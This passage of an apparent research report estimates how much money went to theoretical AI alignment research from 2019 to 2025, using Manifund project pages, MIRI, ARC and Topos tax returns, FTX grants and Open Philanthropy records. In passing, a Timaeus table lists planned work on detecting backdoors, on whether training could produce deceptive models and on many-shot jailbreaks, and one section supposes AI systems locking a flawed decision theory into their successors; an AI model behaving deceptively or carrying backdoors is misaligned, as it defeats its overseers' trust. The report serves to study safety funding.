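Core theory received none of the roughly $3.1 million in anonymous grants, and mixed theory received about 2 per cent. Many of the other anonymous grants paid for policy work, biosecurity or a change of career, where a public link to the fund might be awkward. The withheld grants may well be similar, and if so, leaving them out would lower the total very little. Still, a theorist might want secrecy for the same reason as MIRI, to avoid helping others build more powerful systems. Zhang also suspects that some grantees ask for anonymity because having their funding made public can be a nuisance, and theorists could feel the same way.

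| Decision | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| As classified, with missing periods scaled | $1.90M | $4.19M |
| Identified grants only | $1.27M | $2.68M |
| Withheld grants have the same share of theory | $2.02M | $4.47M |
| Withheld grants have twice the share | $2.15M | $4.75M |
| SERI MATS counts as mixed | $1.90M | $4.50M |
| Turner's 2023 grant counts as neither | $1.90M | $3.97M |
| The 16 unclear entries count as core | $2.69M | $4.98M |

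The unclear entries could add three times as much to the core total as the withheld grants would at the doubled share. Most of the unclear entries have a named recipient, so a researcher could classify those by looking up what that person published. Classifying the database's entries for the missing periods line by line could also improve the scaled figures.

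## Manifund's regrants and public project pages

Manifund funded little theoretical alignment research from 2023 to 2025, an estimated total of roughly $100,000 for core theory, or $420,000 with mixed theory counted in full. Its project pages are unusually informative because they include the applicant's proposal, donors' comments and the recipient's reports. The site also keeps proposals that nobody funded.

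### How money moves on the site

Anyone looking for funding can post a project on Manifund, and donors and regrantors decide whether to support it. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with their mission. Once they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site for them to withdraw.

The legal grantor is Manifold for Charity, a Texas charity. Recipients must sign Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, which restricts the money to the named project unless the charity approves a change in advance. For most Manifund grants, the project therefore determines the class. The "general support" label, which makes much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list hard to classify, is rare here.

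Manifund recruits specialists, mostly in AI safety, as regrantors for each annual cycle, as its staff explain in *Manifund 2025 Regrants*. Their budgets have ranged from $50,000 to $400,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Manifund*, a partly machine-written profile. Regrantors can fund posted projects or seek out others. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Donors who don't want to choose projects themselves can add to a regrantor's budget.

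Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that the programme gave $5.1 million in total, through 331 grants by 22 regrantors. About $2.0 million of this was given in the "2025" cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026.

Other organisations also run programmes on the site. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* describes a round of small grants to forecasting projects that Scott Alexander ran there. Applicants could ask for up to $20,000 and could also sell shares in their projects to investors. Manifund handled the technology. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, also makes some of its grants through Manifund. In both cases someone else supplies the money and chooses the recipients, so Manifund only passes the money on.

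Regrants clearly count as Manifund's spending. Direct public donations are less clear, because the donors choose the projects. They count here because no other funder's list includes them. A gift from another fund should count as that fund's money, but the transaction history on a recipient's profile shows only dates and amounts, so it is not always possible to distinguish these gifts from public donations.

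### Timaeus, from proposal to final report

Timaeus raised money on Manifund for two projects, which together make up more than half of the theory funding identified on the site. Jesse Hoogland, the director of Timaeus at the time, reported on both.

In 2023 the team asked for funding for six months of work on "Scoping Developmental Interpretability". They wanted to know whether phase transitions, abrupt changes during training, explain how structure forms inside a neural network. They planned to use quantities from singular learning theory to look for these changes in networks that other researchers had already studied closely, then compare the changes with the structures found at the end of training.

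Manifund asks applicants how their projects could do harm. The team answered that its research might speed up the development of more capable AI, but declined to explain how. Its proposal included a fellowship to assess the risk. The team had no other funding yet, but had sent broader requests to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The transaction history on Hoogland's profile lists eight donations to the project, totalling $144,650. The first was $100,000, or 69 per cent of the total, and the smallest was $45. The total was apparently the full amount requested, and the team withdrew all of it in late 2023. Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $455,400 for the group that year, so Manifund's share of the combined total was about a quarter.

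Hoogland later called the project a major success. The team had analysed the first two cases on its list but had not finished classifying the variables involved in each transition. This is his own assessment, but readers can compare his report with the original goals on the same page.

The second project, "Next Steps in Developmental Interpretability", went less smoothly. In 2024 Hoogland asked for $670,000 for four pieces of research. Donors gave $50,000, $30,000 and five small amounts totaling $680, so the project raised $80,680, or 12 per cent of its goal. His final report, from August 2026, describes what happened to each piece:

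| Proposed work | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Tests that tell whether a model has memorised a benchmark or learned something general | The team started here, but never published the study; some ideas went into a later paper |
| Detecting backdoors | The team built no detector; someone else completed a similar project |
| Why training favours simple solutions, and whether this could produce deceptive models | A position paper, followed by applied work |
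| Jailbreaks that use a large number of examples | The team did not do this project, but studied related questions |

The UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the rest of Timaeus's funding. Because Timaeus had several grants at once, there is no good way to divide the $80,680 among the four pieces of work.

Both projects count as "mixed", like Timaeus's other grants. A stricter reader could classify them as "neither", because most of the work consisted of measurements on trained networks. The position paper on simple solutions is the closest to theory.

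### The theory projects and the reasons for funding them

The table lists the theory projects identified on the site. The amounts for 2025 are regrants only, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Project | Year | Raised | Sought | Donors | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping Developmental Interpretability | 2023 | $144,650 | Apparently the same | Eight donations | Mixed |
| Next Steps in Developmental Interpretability | 2024 | $80,680 | $670,000 | Seven donations | Mixed |
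| Acausal research and interventions | 2025 | $70,000, plus $10,000 in January 2026 | At least one salary, with a low minimum | Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla, Ryan Kidd | Mixed |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | 2025 | $40,000 | Support for one researcher | Thomas Larsen | Core |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | $25,000 | General or programme funding | Gavin Leech | Mixed |
| Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents | Undated | $0 | About a year of a researcher's costs | None | Core, if it had received money |

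The only identified core grant paid for Thane Ruthenis's research. Ruthenis wants to build a world model (a system that predicts how the world behaves) that has no goals of its own and that people can fully understand. In *Research Agenda* he describes his approach to alignment as agent foundations, offers rewards for finding flaws in the plan, and says he wants more sources of funding.

One donor, a junior researcher with a similar but less theoretical project, wrote on Manifund that he found the decision difficult. He thought Ruthenis was rigorous and the idea interesting, but he had little experience judging theory and was somewhat more sceptical of it than of experiments. He added that readers more optimistic about theory should like the project more than he did. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had the same difficulty with Vanessa Kosoy's work.

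The acausal project is about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It focuses mainly on how AI systems will treat other agents that reason as they do. Suppose two copies of an AI system must each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice will cause. It cannot affect its copy's choice, and it gets more by defecting whatever the copy does, so both copies defect and get 1. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and both copies cooperate. Neither copy causes the other to cooperate, which is why researchers call such interactions "acausal".

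Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen posted the project on Manifund. They worry that ordinary training will push AI systems towards causal decision theory, and that the systems will then stay there because an agent that follows this theory has reason to make sure its successors do too. Greater intelligence would therefore not necessarily correct the mistake. The team planned theoretical work, experiments on language models and efforts to persuade AI companies to change their training, so the grant counts as mixed.

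Larsen had asked several people he trusted about the team, and all of them were positive. He also wrote that the subject was so difficult that the team might make no progress, and that any progress might not be beneficial. One argument for giving anyway was that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, does not fund this kind of work. He first wrote that Open Philanthropy did not fund it, then corrected himself because its staff could still recommend such grants to other donors. Months later he gave the project the rest of his budget because it had attracted fewer donors than he expected.

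Larsen supplied $70,000 of the $135,000 for theory in 2025, including all the core funding. Over the full cycle, he gave these two projects $80,000 of his $100,000 in regrants. With a different regrantor, the core total could easily have been zero. The index for the cycle lists no grants to ARC, Topos, ALTER, Simplex or Timaeus.

Three other regrants can't be classified from their titles: $15,000 for the "Groundless Alignment Residency 2025", $10,000 for "Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics" and $2,000 for the "Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026". The main figures count them in neither class.

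### The totals and Manifund's overall volume

The identified grants total $40,000 for core theory, or $360,330 including mixed theory. Theory was a small and shrinking share of the money on the site.

| Year | Manifund's volume | Core theory | Broad total | Broad total as share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.06M for all causes | $0 | $144,650 | 7% |
| 2024 | $1.5M for AI safety | $0 | $80,680 | 5% |
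| 2025 | About $6M | $40,000 | $135,000 | 2% |

The 2023 volume comes from Longterm Wiki, the 2024 volume from McAleese, and the 2025 volume from the 2026 digest of funders. Longterm Wiki also estimates that about 40 per cent of the 2023 money went to AI safety. If so, Timaeus received about 18 per cent of that year's AI safety money.

Regrants from April to December 2025 total about $1.14 million, so roughly four fifths of the $6 million volume for 2025 came from direct donations, other organisations' programmes and any regrants made before April. Core theory received 3.5 per cent of the $1.14 million, and the broad total was 12 per cent.

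The count for earlier years covers only Timaeus, although regrantors gave away about $3.1 million before April 2025. In the 2025 cycle, 2 per cent of the regranted money went to core theory. The same share of the earlier regrants would be about $62,000, which raises the core total to $102,000 and the broad total to $422,000. A similar adjustment for mixed theory would add nothing, because the funding for Timaeus's two projects already exceeds the amount estimated this way.

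One possible omission is larger than this adjustment. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, seems to have received $100,000 through Manifund, but he is not among the 2025 grantees. The money may have come in an earlier cycle or from donors without a regranting budget.

| Decision | Core total | Broad total |
|---|---|---|
| Identified grants, with earlier core regrants scaled | $102,000 | $422,000 |
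| Identified grants only | $40,000 | $360,000 |
| Identified grants plus $100,000 for Demski | $140,000 | $460,000 |
| The three vague regrants count as core | $129,000 | $449,000 |
| Timaeus's two projects count as neither | $102,000 | $197,000 |
| The rest of the 2025 volume has the same theory share as the regrants | $270,000 | $1.0M |

The last row is probably too high, because some of that money belongs to other funders, but it shows that direct donations are the largest unknown. Even so, Manifund's core total would stay well below the Long-Term Future Fund's $1.9 million.

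For comparison, Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 in January 2024 for a set of 3,600 questions that tests whether AI models have dangerous knowledge. That regrant exceeds the broad total for theory in any of the three years.

### What the pages leave out

Donors on Manifund give their reasons in public, and other researchers can comment. Demski, for example, wrote that he knew two people behind a proposed programme, had some trust in their taste and wanted to be involved. Recommendations to the Long-Term Future Fund normally stay private. Public comments may be kinder than private ones, since the applicant will read them.

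Manifund project pages show funding from other sources only if the applicant mentions it. In 2023 the Timaeus team wrote that it had secured no other funding, which was accurate at the time but out of date within months. A researcher who relied on that page would miss most of the group's income for the year.

Information about what happened after a grant also depends on the recipient. Months after its first regrants, the acausal team reported that it had not yet drawn on the money for Cooper's salary and was now focusing on measuring and improving how well language models reason about philosophical questions. So a 2025 grant paid for little or no work in 2025, and the work had moved away from theory. Nguyen later filed a final report with a breakdown of spending. Manifund's staff also describe in *Regranting in 2026* past successes such as Hendrycks's grant, but they wrote it to argue for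 the programme and had an incentive to choose the best examples.

### Proposals that nobody funded

CORAL asked for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* sets out a plan that is clearly core theory. Part of it concerns several agents learning about each other. Classical learning theory typically guarantees good results only when the truth is among the possibilities a learner considers. Two agents that model each other tend not to meet this condition, because each would need to consider a possibility that contains a learner as complex as itself. Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesianism would avoid the problem.

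The page has no comments, so it is unclear whether donors doubted the research, could not follow it or never saw it. Kosoy also listed the group's other funders, which had covered about $400,000 of spending over the previous year and included MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. If a third researcher cost as much as each of the two existing ones, the proposal was for about $200,000.

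An unfunded proposal adds nothing to either total, because no money reached a researcher. It is some evidence of unmet demand, meaning work that theorists were ready to do but could not pay for. The simplest measure of that demand is the funding goal minus the amount raised. For Timaeus in 2024 this gives $589,320, about 40 per cent more than the broad total for 2023 to 2025.

That figure is misleading because other funders supplied the rest of the group's budget. Applicants often send similar requests to several funders, so adding up the shortfalls on each funder's site would count some needs more than once. Applicants can also easily inflate their goals, since they lose nothing by asking for more. However, theorists who expect their proposals to fail may never post them, so their needs go uncounted.

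A better measure of the shortfall would subtract everything the applicant raised elsewhere and leave out projects that donors considered and rejected on their merits. By this measure, Timaeus's shortfall in 2024 was close to zero, while CORAL's could have been anywhere up to the full $200,000. Regrantors spent $2.0 million of their $2.1 million budget in the 2025 cycle, so a $200,000 grant would have required new donations or cuts to other projects.

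## Checking the lists against recipients' accounts and headcounts

The four small funders paid for only a small part of the work at MIRI and ARC, the two best-known groups in alignment theory. MIRI spent $39.3 million from 2019 to 2024, while the funders' records show $937,000 in grants to MIRI. Large gifts from individuals and savings from earlier years covered much of the difference. The lists give a more complete picture of funding for independent researchers and small groups, whose estimated costs are close to the grants recorded for them in 2025.

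The evidence for the larger groups comes from Form 990, a public tax return that most US charities file every year. It gives the charity's income, spending and the pay of its senior and best-paid staff. The line for "contributions" combines private gifts with government grants, and the public copies leave out donors' names.

### MIRI's gifts and reserves

The table's figures are in millions of dollars and come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects MIRI's tax returns. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. The last column gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for MIRI's own work.

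| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end | Small funders' grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.55 | 6.05 | 8.62 | 0 |
| 2020 | 7.63 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 0.88 |
| 2021 | 25.77 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1.60 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1.20 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0.60 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **41.34** | **39.29** | | **0.94** |

The last column could miss a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, because the estimate for that year is not built from individual grants. It also leaves out the $546,000 that MIRI was to receive for AI Impacts, probably a large part of MIRI's contributions for 2022 or 2023.

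MIRI spent $13.8 million in 2019 and 2020, the years when it counts as core theory. The small funders' grants equalled 6 per cent of that spending, which was about four and a half times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's core total for 2019 to 2025.

Two gifts in cryptocurrency explain most of the jump in 2021. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, a token used to govern a lending project, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The same investor had given about $1 million in 2017. The other gift came from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and was worth about $4.3 million according to MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021). Together the two gifts were worth $19.9 million, or 77 per cent of the year's contributions. The remaining $5.9 million came from other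 donors, and none of it appears on the small funders' lists.

The year in which a gift counts makes a big difference. Under the convention used for the grant lists, all $19.9 million would count as mixed theory in 2021, which is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's broad total for all seven years. But the anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of their gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million only from 2025. The agent foundations team left in mid-2024, so at least 36 per cent of that donor's gift cannot have paid for the team's work.

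MIRI paid for its work mostly from its reserves after 2021. From 2022 to 2024, it spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million in contributions. Someone who read only a grant list for those years would think MIRI had almost no money, although it was spending more than $5 million a year.

The returns also show that in 2024 MIRI paid the theorists Scott Garrabrant $519,569 and Abram Demski $302,026, including benefits and other compensation. Both amounts are high for people who left halfway through the year, and may include severance. Together they total about $822,000, more than the four funders' core grants for 2024, which total about $708,000 including the estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund's missing months.

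MIRI paid James Payor $124,500 in 2019, which fits counting his Lightspeed grant as core. It paid Vivek Hebbar, a research fellow, $185,272 in 2023. If he is the person behind Lightspeed's $269,200 "Hebbar Cognition Theory" grant, the case for counting that grant as core is a little stronger. MIRI's best-paid employee in 2019, 2020 and 2021 was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. This supports the view that MIRI's work in 2019 and 2020 was mainly engineering and that its grants from those years belong in mixed theory.

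MIRI was also a small funder. The totals in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) imply that it gave $318,000 in grants in 2023 and $280,536 in 2024. Some of this may have gone to theorists, since MIRI paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend. The same return divides MIRI's direct programme spending for 2024 into two amounts, $1.76 million and $3.25 million, for research and outreach. MIRI described the research as technical work on AI governance, so neither amount is a good measure of spending on theory.

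MIRI probably claimed nearly all of its $1,607,000 matching pledge from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* gives $1,802,437 in donations and $1,600,000 in matching funds. However, MIRI is well known and has many donors, so smaller groups may have had more trouble raising enough to claim their matching funds.

### ARC's theory and evaluations money

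ARC's accounts are harder to use because they combine its theory work with that of the evaluations team that became METR. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the funders' lists and from Siviq and Intellispect, two sites that republish tax returns.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Small funders' grants | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
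| 2022 | 4.47 | 1.43 | 2.18 | 1.52 |
| 2023 | 10.04 | 6.27 | 3.25 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5.22 | 9.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20.20** | **16.90** | **5.62** | **1.52** |

Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, $265,000 and the $1.25 million over two years. Good Ventures dates the earlier grant to March 2022. Subtracting these and the small funders' grants leaves $13.1 million of ARC's contributions, or 65 per cent, with no named source. The yearly gaps are less reliable than the total, because ARC may have received money from the second 2022 round in 2023.

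Most of the unexplained money probably paid for evaluations. ARC spent $6.64 million on evaluations in 2024, including $4.55 million in cash and other assets that it transferred to METR. According to ARC's return, METR's separation from ARC took until May 2024, five months after METR became a nonprofit. ARC counts as core theory in 2024, but counting its whole budget for that year as theory would overstate theory spending several times over.

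ARC reported $1.88 million of spending on its theory programme in 2024. Adding a proportional share of management costs brings this to about $2.1 million. ARC's only grant from the four funders that year was $197,000, about a tenth of the cost.

The programme was much cheaper at first. According to Siviq, ARC spent $153,352 in all of 2021, the year of its report on eliciting latent knowledge. None of the grants identified on the four funders' lists contributed to that spending.

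The 2022 return also offers a check on how to divide ARC's $2,179,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The simplest headcount split gave theory $623,000 to $726,000, but it assumed that everyone cost the same. Paul Christiano took no pay, while Mark Xu, who had co-written the report on latent knowledge, earned $365,792, more than half of ARC's total salaries. ARC also gave $262,000 in grants and awards, probably mostly prizes from its theory contest.

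Xu's pay and the awards come to $627,792, or 44 per cent of ARC's spending in 2022. The same share of the grant would be $960,000, close to the top of the range obtained by assuming that contractors cost half as much as theorists. This figure is rough because ARC would have spent much of the grant after 2022, when evaluations were growing quickly and theory's share of the budget was probably smaller.

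A low estimate of ARC's theory spending from 2021 to 2024 is $3.3 million, which assumes that theory cost the same in 2023 as in 2022. If it cost as much in 2023 as in 2024, the total is $4.5 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supplied $1.16 million, or between 25 and 35 per cent of that total, counting 44 per cent of its 2022 grant and all of its 2024 grant.

### Money from the FTX Future Fund

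The FTX Future Fund was the grantmaking programme of the FTX Foundation, the charity attached to the FTX cryptocurrency exchange. It gave or offered money to at least three recipients connected with theory. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the fund gave $1.25 million to ARC and $1.5 million to Cornell University. The Cornell grant is evidently the one McAleese lists for Lionel Levine's alignment theory.

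The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it intended to return its full $1.25 million grant because the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC had not spent most of the grant, and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It set the money aside in the meantime.

The accounts are consistent with ARC having repaid the FTX grant. At the end of 2022 ARC had "other liabilities" of exactly $1,250,000, presumably the grant. A year later that entry was gone, and ARC's only liabilities were $277,151 in ordinary bills and accrued expenses. ARC could instead have decided to keep the money and recorded it as income, but repayment is the simpler explanation.

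The Topos Institute turned down funding from the FTX Foundation. Its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), published about a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy, describes a "now declined funding relationship", apparently connected with a research retreat planned for January 2023. No FTX money should therefore count as funding for theory at Topos or ARC. The one large uncertainty is Cornell's $1.5 million, which equals about half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's core total for the whole period.

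### Topos and public money

Topos depended more on the Survival and Flourishing Fund than MIRI or ARC did. The table's figures come from ProPublica's *Topos Institute* and are in thousands of dollars. Topos's financial year ends in September, so a grant made late in a calendar year falls in the next financial year.

| Year | Contributions, year to September | Spending, year to September | Fund's grants, calendar year |
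|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 256 | 89 | 295 |
| 2021 | 699 | 672 | 450 |
| 2022 | 1,444 | 1,132 | 1,050 |
| 2023 | 1,948 | 1,701 | 73 |
| 2024 | 1,776 | 1,902 | 613 |
| **Total** | **6,123** | **5,495** | **2,481** |

The fund's grants equal 41 per cent of the contributions. Some of the other $3.6 million probably came from the US government. ProPublica lists audits as well as tax returns for Topos, but no audits for MIRI. Nonprofits must have these audits if they spend at least $750,000 of federal grant money in a year. If Topos spent that much in 2024, federal money covered at least 39 per cent of its spending.

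The broad total counts Topos's general support in full, which seems too generous. But if federal grants paid for the scientific modelling and software, a larger share of the fund's money could have gone to alignment. The accounts don't show whether this happened. Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990* reports $1.11 million for the research programme and lists mathematics and tools for collaborative modelling among the year's highlights, but it doesn't break that figure down by funder.

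### CORAL and Orthogonal

Small groups often file no tax return of their own. Ashgro, CORAL's fiscal sponsor, would report CORAL's money together with that of other projects.

Kosoy's own account of CORAL's spending is more useful. She puts it at about $400,000 in a year for two researchers. Over all seven years, the lists show $140,000 for CORAL and about $200,000 for Kosoy herself, which together would not have covered that one year. Some of CORAL's other funding came from a British government body, so the small funders' lists omit public money here too.

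Orthogonal does not seem to have published a budget. The $713,000 it was due to receive in 2023 would have paid for one researcher for about three and a half years at CORAL's cost per person, or almost seven years on the $105,000 stipend in the earlier Long-Term Future Fund example.

### Omissions and outside money

The gaps in these accounts have two causes. Sometimes one of the four funders paid for theory but left the money off its public list. More often, the money came from someone else.

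| Money missing from the four lists | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal's speculation grant above the recommended amount | $220,000 | Omission |
| Theory among the Long-Term Future Fund's withheld grants, if it had the usual core share | $126,000 | Omission |
| Demski's money through Manifund | Possibly $100,000 | Omission |
| Payor's speculation grant above the recommended amount | $8,000 | Omission |
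| MIRI's two cryptocurrency gifts | $19.9M | Outside money |
| MIRI's other contributions, 2019–2024 | About $20M | Outside money |
| ARC's contributions with no named source | $13.1M | Outside money, probably mostly for evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC | $1.5M | Outside money |
| The rest of Topos's contributions | $3.6M | Outside money, probably in part federal |
| FTX's grant to Cornell | $1.5M | Outside money; may never have arrived |

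The omissions add up to about $450,000, all of which would go in the core total. The outside money is more than a hundred times that amount, though much of it did not pay for theory.

The division is less certain for unnamed donors. Jaan Tallinn, who funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, sometimes gives directly, as he did to the MIT group, and he could have given to MIRI or ARC in the same way. Such a gift would count as outside money here because the four funders did not choose it.

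### Counting theorists instead of grants

A second check multiplies the number of people doing core theory by the cost of employing them. The estimate below is for a year around 2024 and counts people who appear, by name or in a headcount, in the groups' accounts and the funders' records.

| Group | Full-time theorists | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's theory team | 7 | $269,000 | $1.88M |
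| Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat | 3 | $232,000 | $0.70M |
| CORAL | 2 | $200,000 | $0.40M |
| John Wentworth, David Lorell, Payor and Thane Ruthenis | 4 | $200,000 | $0.80M |
| Researchers on short stipends | 3 | $105,000 | $0.32M |
| **Total** | **19** | **$215,000 on average** | **$4.1M** |

ARC's figure is its reported spending on theory, excluding management costs, divided by seven full-time posts. Five are the well-paid researchers named in its return for 2024, including the president, Jacob Hilton. The other two posts represent about eight visitors, also reported in the return, assuming each stayed for three months.

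The $232,000 for the former MIRI theorists is MIRI's total spending in 2024 divided by its 28 employees. CORAL's cost comes from Kosoy's account, and the four independent researchers are assumed to cost the same. The estimate for the last group is based on the Long-Term Future Fund's core grants for 2023. The fund gave $319,000 to ten people other than Kosoy, enough for about three full-time stipends.

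The four funders' core grants come to about $0.7 million for 2024 (17 per cent of the estimated cost) and $1.9 million for 2025 (46 per cent). Without ARC, the estimate falls to $2.2 million. The 2025 grants, none of which went to ARC, equal 86 per cent of that, and the 2024 grants to other core recipients equal 23 per cent. Averaging the two years is fairer because a grant often pays for work in the following year. The average is about $1.2 million, or 55 per cent.

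The result is sensitive to the number of people and their pay, and each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| As in the table above | $4.1M |
| Everyone outside ARC costs $105,000 | $3.1M |
| Everyone outside ARC costs $269,000 | $5.1M |
| There are twice as many theorists outside ARC, at the same average cost | $6.3M |
| The Shallow Review's 56 core outputs took 19 people, at about three each and $200,000 per person | $3.7M |
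| The same outputs took 28 people, at two each | $5.6M |

The last two rows don't depend on the funders' lists. They use the 2025 review's count of papers and posts, excluding its entry for other work on corrigibility. The number of papers and posts is a poor measure of paid staff, because many papers have several authors, some of them academics with university salaries. But both rows fall within the range based on named people, so a tenfold error in either direction is unlikely.

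The count of named people is an imperfect test of the lists because most of those outside ARC and MIRI are known because one of the four funders supported them. The count is therefore likely to miss theorists who live on savings, university pay or private gifts. It also leaves out AFFINE's staff. Each additional full-time theorist adds roughly $200,000 a year.

Headcounts also allow a rough estimate of how much MIRI spent on theory when it was a mixed group. Intellispect lists 32 employees and $5.3 million of spending for MIRI in 2022, about $167,000 per person. If three to five of those employees worked on agent foundations, that research cost $0.5 million to $0.8 million, or 9 to 16 per cent of the budget. The same shares of the $22.3 million that MIRI spent from 2021 to mid-2024 would be $2.1 million to $3.5 million. These amounts are probably too low, because the employee count can include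 part-year staff and MIRI's remaining work on its 2017 programme may have included some theory.

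## Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment theory

Open Philanthropy recommended at least $10.4 million for core theory from 2019 to 2025, or $11.9 million if mixed theory is counted in full. All the core money went to MIRI in two general support grants. These grants made up about half of the roughly $20 million that MIRI received from donors other than the small funders and the two cryptocurrency donors.

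Both totals are minimums because they cover only MIRI, ARC and a few borderline grants. They leave out any money for university theorists such as Scott Aaronson's group, for workshops and fellowships, and for theoretical projects under Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for technical safety proposals. Classifying every grant in the database would probably raise both totals.

### One grant on two websites

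Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff. Open Philanthropy's staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. Both organisations publish lists of grants, so adding the lists together would count the same money twice.

The two entries can also differ. For MIRI's 2020 grant, Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750, while Open Philanthropy lists $7,703,750. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who had begun funding grants alongside Open Philanthropy. The totals here include Delo's share because Open Philanthropy recommended the whole grant.

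### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI began before the period covered here and grew quickly.

| Award | Amount | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | – | – |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | $1,326,250 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | $3,851,875 |

Open Philanthropy added money to its 2019 grant in November of that year and updated the amount on the grant's page. In April 2020, MIRI expected to receive about $1.06 million that year as the second half of the grant (MIRI 2020). Twice that is $2.12 million, which is about $530,000 less than the updated amount, and the difference is probably the November addition.

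MIRI also expected the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. The forecast was accurate, since the two sums total $8.76 million, or 60 per cent of the $14.5 million in spending reported on MIRI's tax returns for those years.

The 2019 and 2020 grants count as core theory because MIRI does in those years. The 2020 grant also paid for work in 2021, when MIRI counts as mixed, so counting by calendar year would move half of that grant, $3.85 million, from core to mixed. The 2017 grant falls outside the period because of its date, but if MIRI spent it evenly, about $2.2 million of it paid for work in 2019 and 2020.

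### ARC and the grants near the boundary

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Core |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Core |
| 2020 | AI Impacts, through MIRI | $50,000 | Neither |
| 2022 | ARC, March | $265,000 | Mixed |
| 2022 | ARC, November | $1,250,000 | Mixed |
| 2022 | SERI MATS, through AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Neither |
| Undated | MATS, two grants | $3,382,029 | Neither |
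| Undated | Adam Jermyn | $19,231 | Neither |
| | **Core total** | **$10,356,250** | |
| | **Broad total** | **$11,871,250** | |

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $1.5 million in total, across two grants. In March 2022 it gave almost as much, $1.44 million, for a single computing cluster to run AI safety experiments.

*AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (Good Ventures, 2020) records a $50,000 grant that went through MIRI but paid for strategic research on AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to AI Impacts paid for the same kind of research.

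Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn Independent AI Alignment Research* describes a grant for "independent technical research on AI alignment", which could mean theory or experiments. The grant is too small to affect the total much either way. Small awards to individuals like this one usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Grants to MATS, formerly SERI MATS, are counted here as neither theoretical nor mixed, as they are for the other funders. Counting all of that money as mixed would raise the broad total by $4.9 million.

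### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Open Philanthropy made its 2016 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations about their research agenda". *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy gave no more than $500,000 because it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was valuable compared with other research directions, and because it found the technical quality of the research hard to evaluate.

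The 2017 grant was a renewal for a much larger amount. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of the 2019 and 2020 grants much as it had in its earlier write-ups. It based the amounts on the "aggregated judgments" of its committee for effective altruism support. Committee members and MIRI's staff reviewed the page about the 2020 grant before publication, but the committee members did not write it.

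The published assessment of MIRI barely changed between the 2017 and 2020 grants, while the yearly amount tripled. The committee may have come to think better of the mathematics, but it may equally have valued MIRI's private research, or the workshops and internships planned for 2019. A funder giving general support doesn't have to separate these reasons, and the published explanation doesn't separate them. The grants are therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had become more optimistic about theory.

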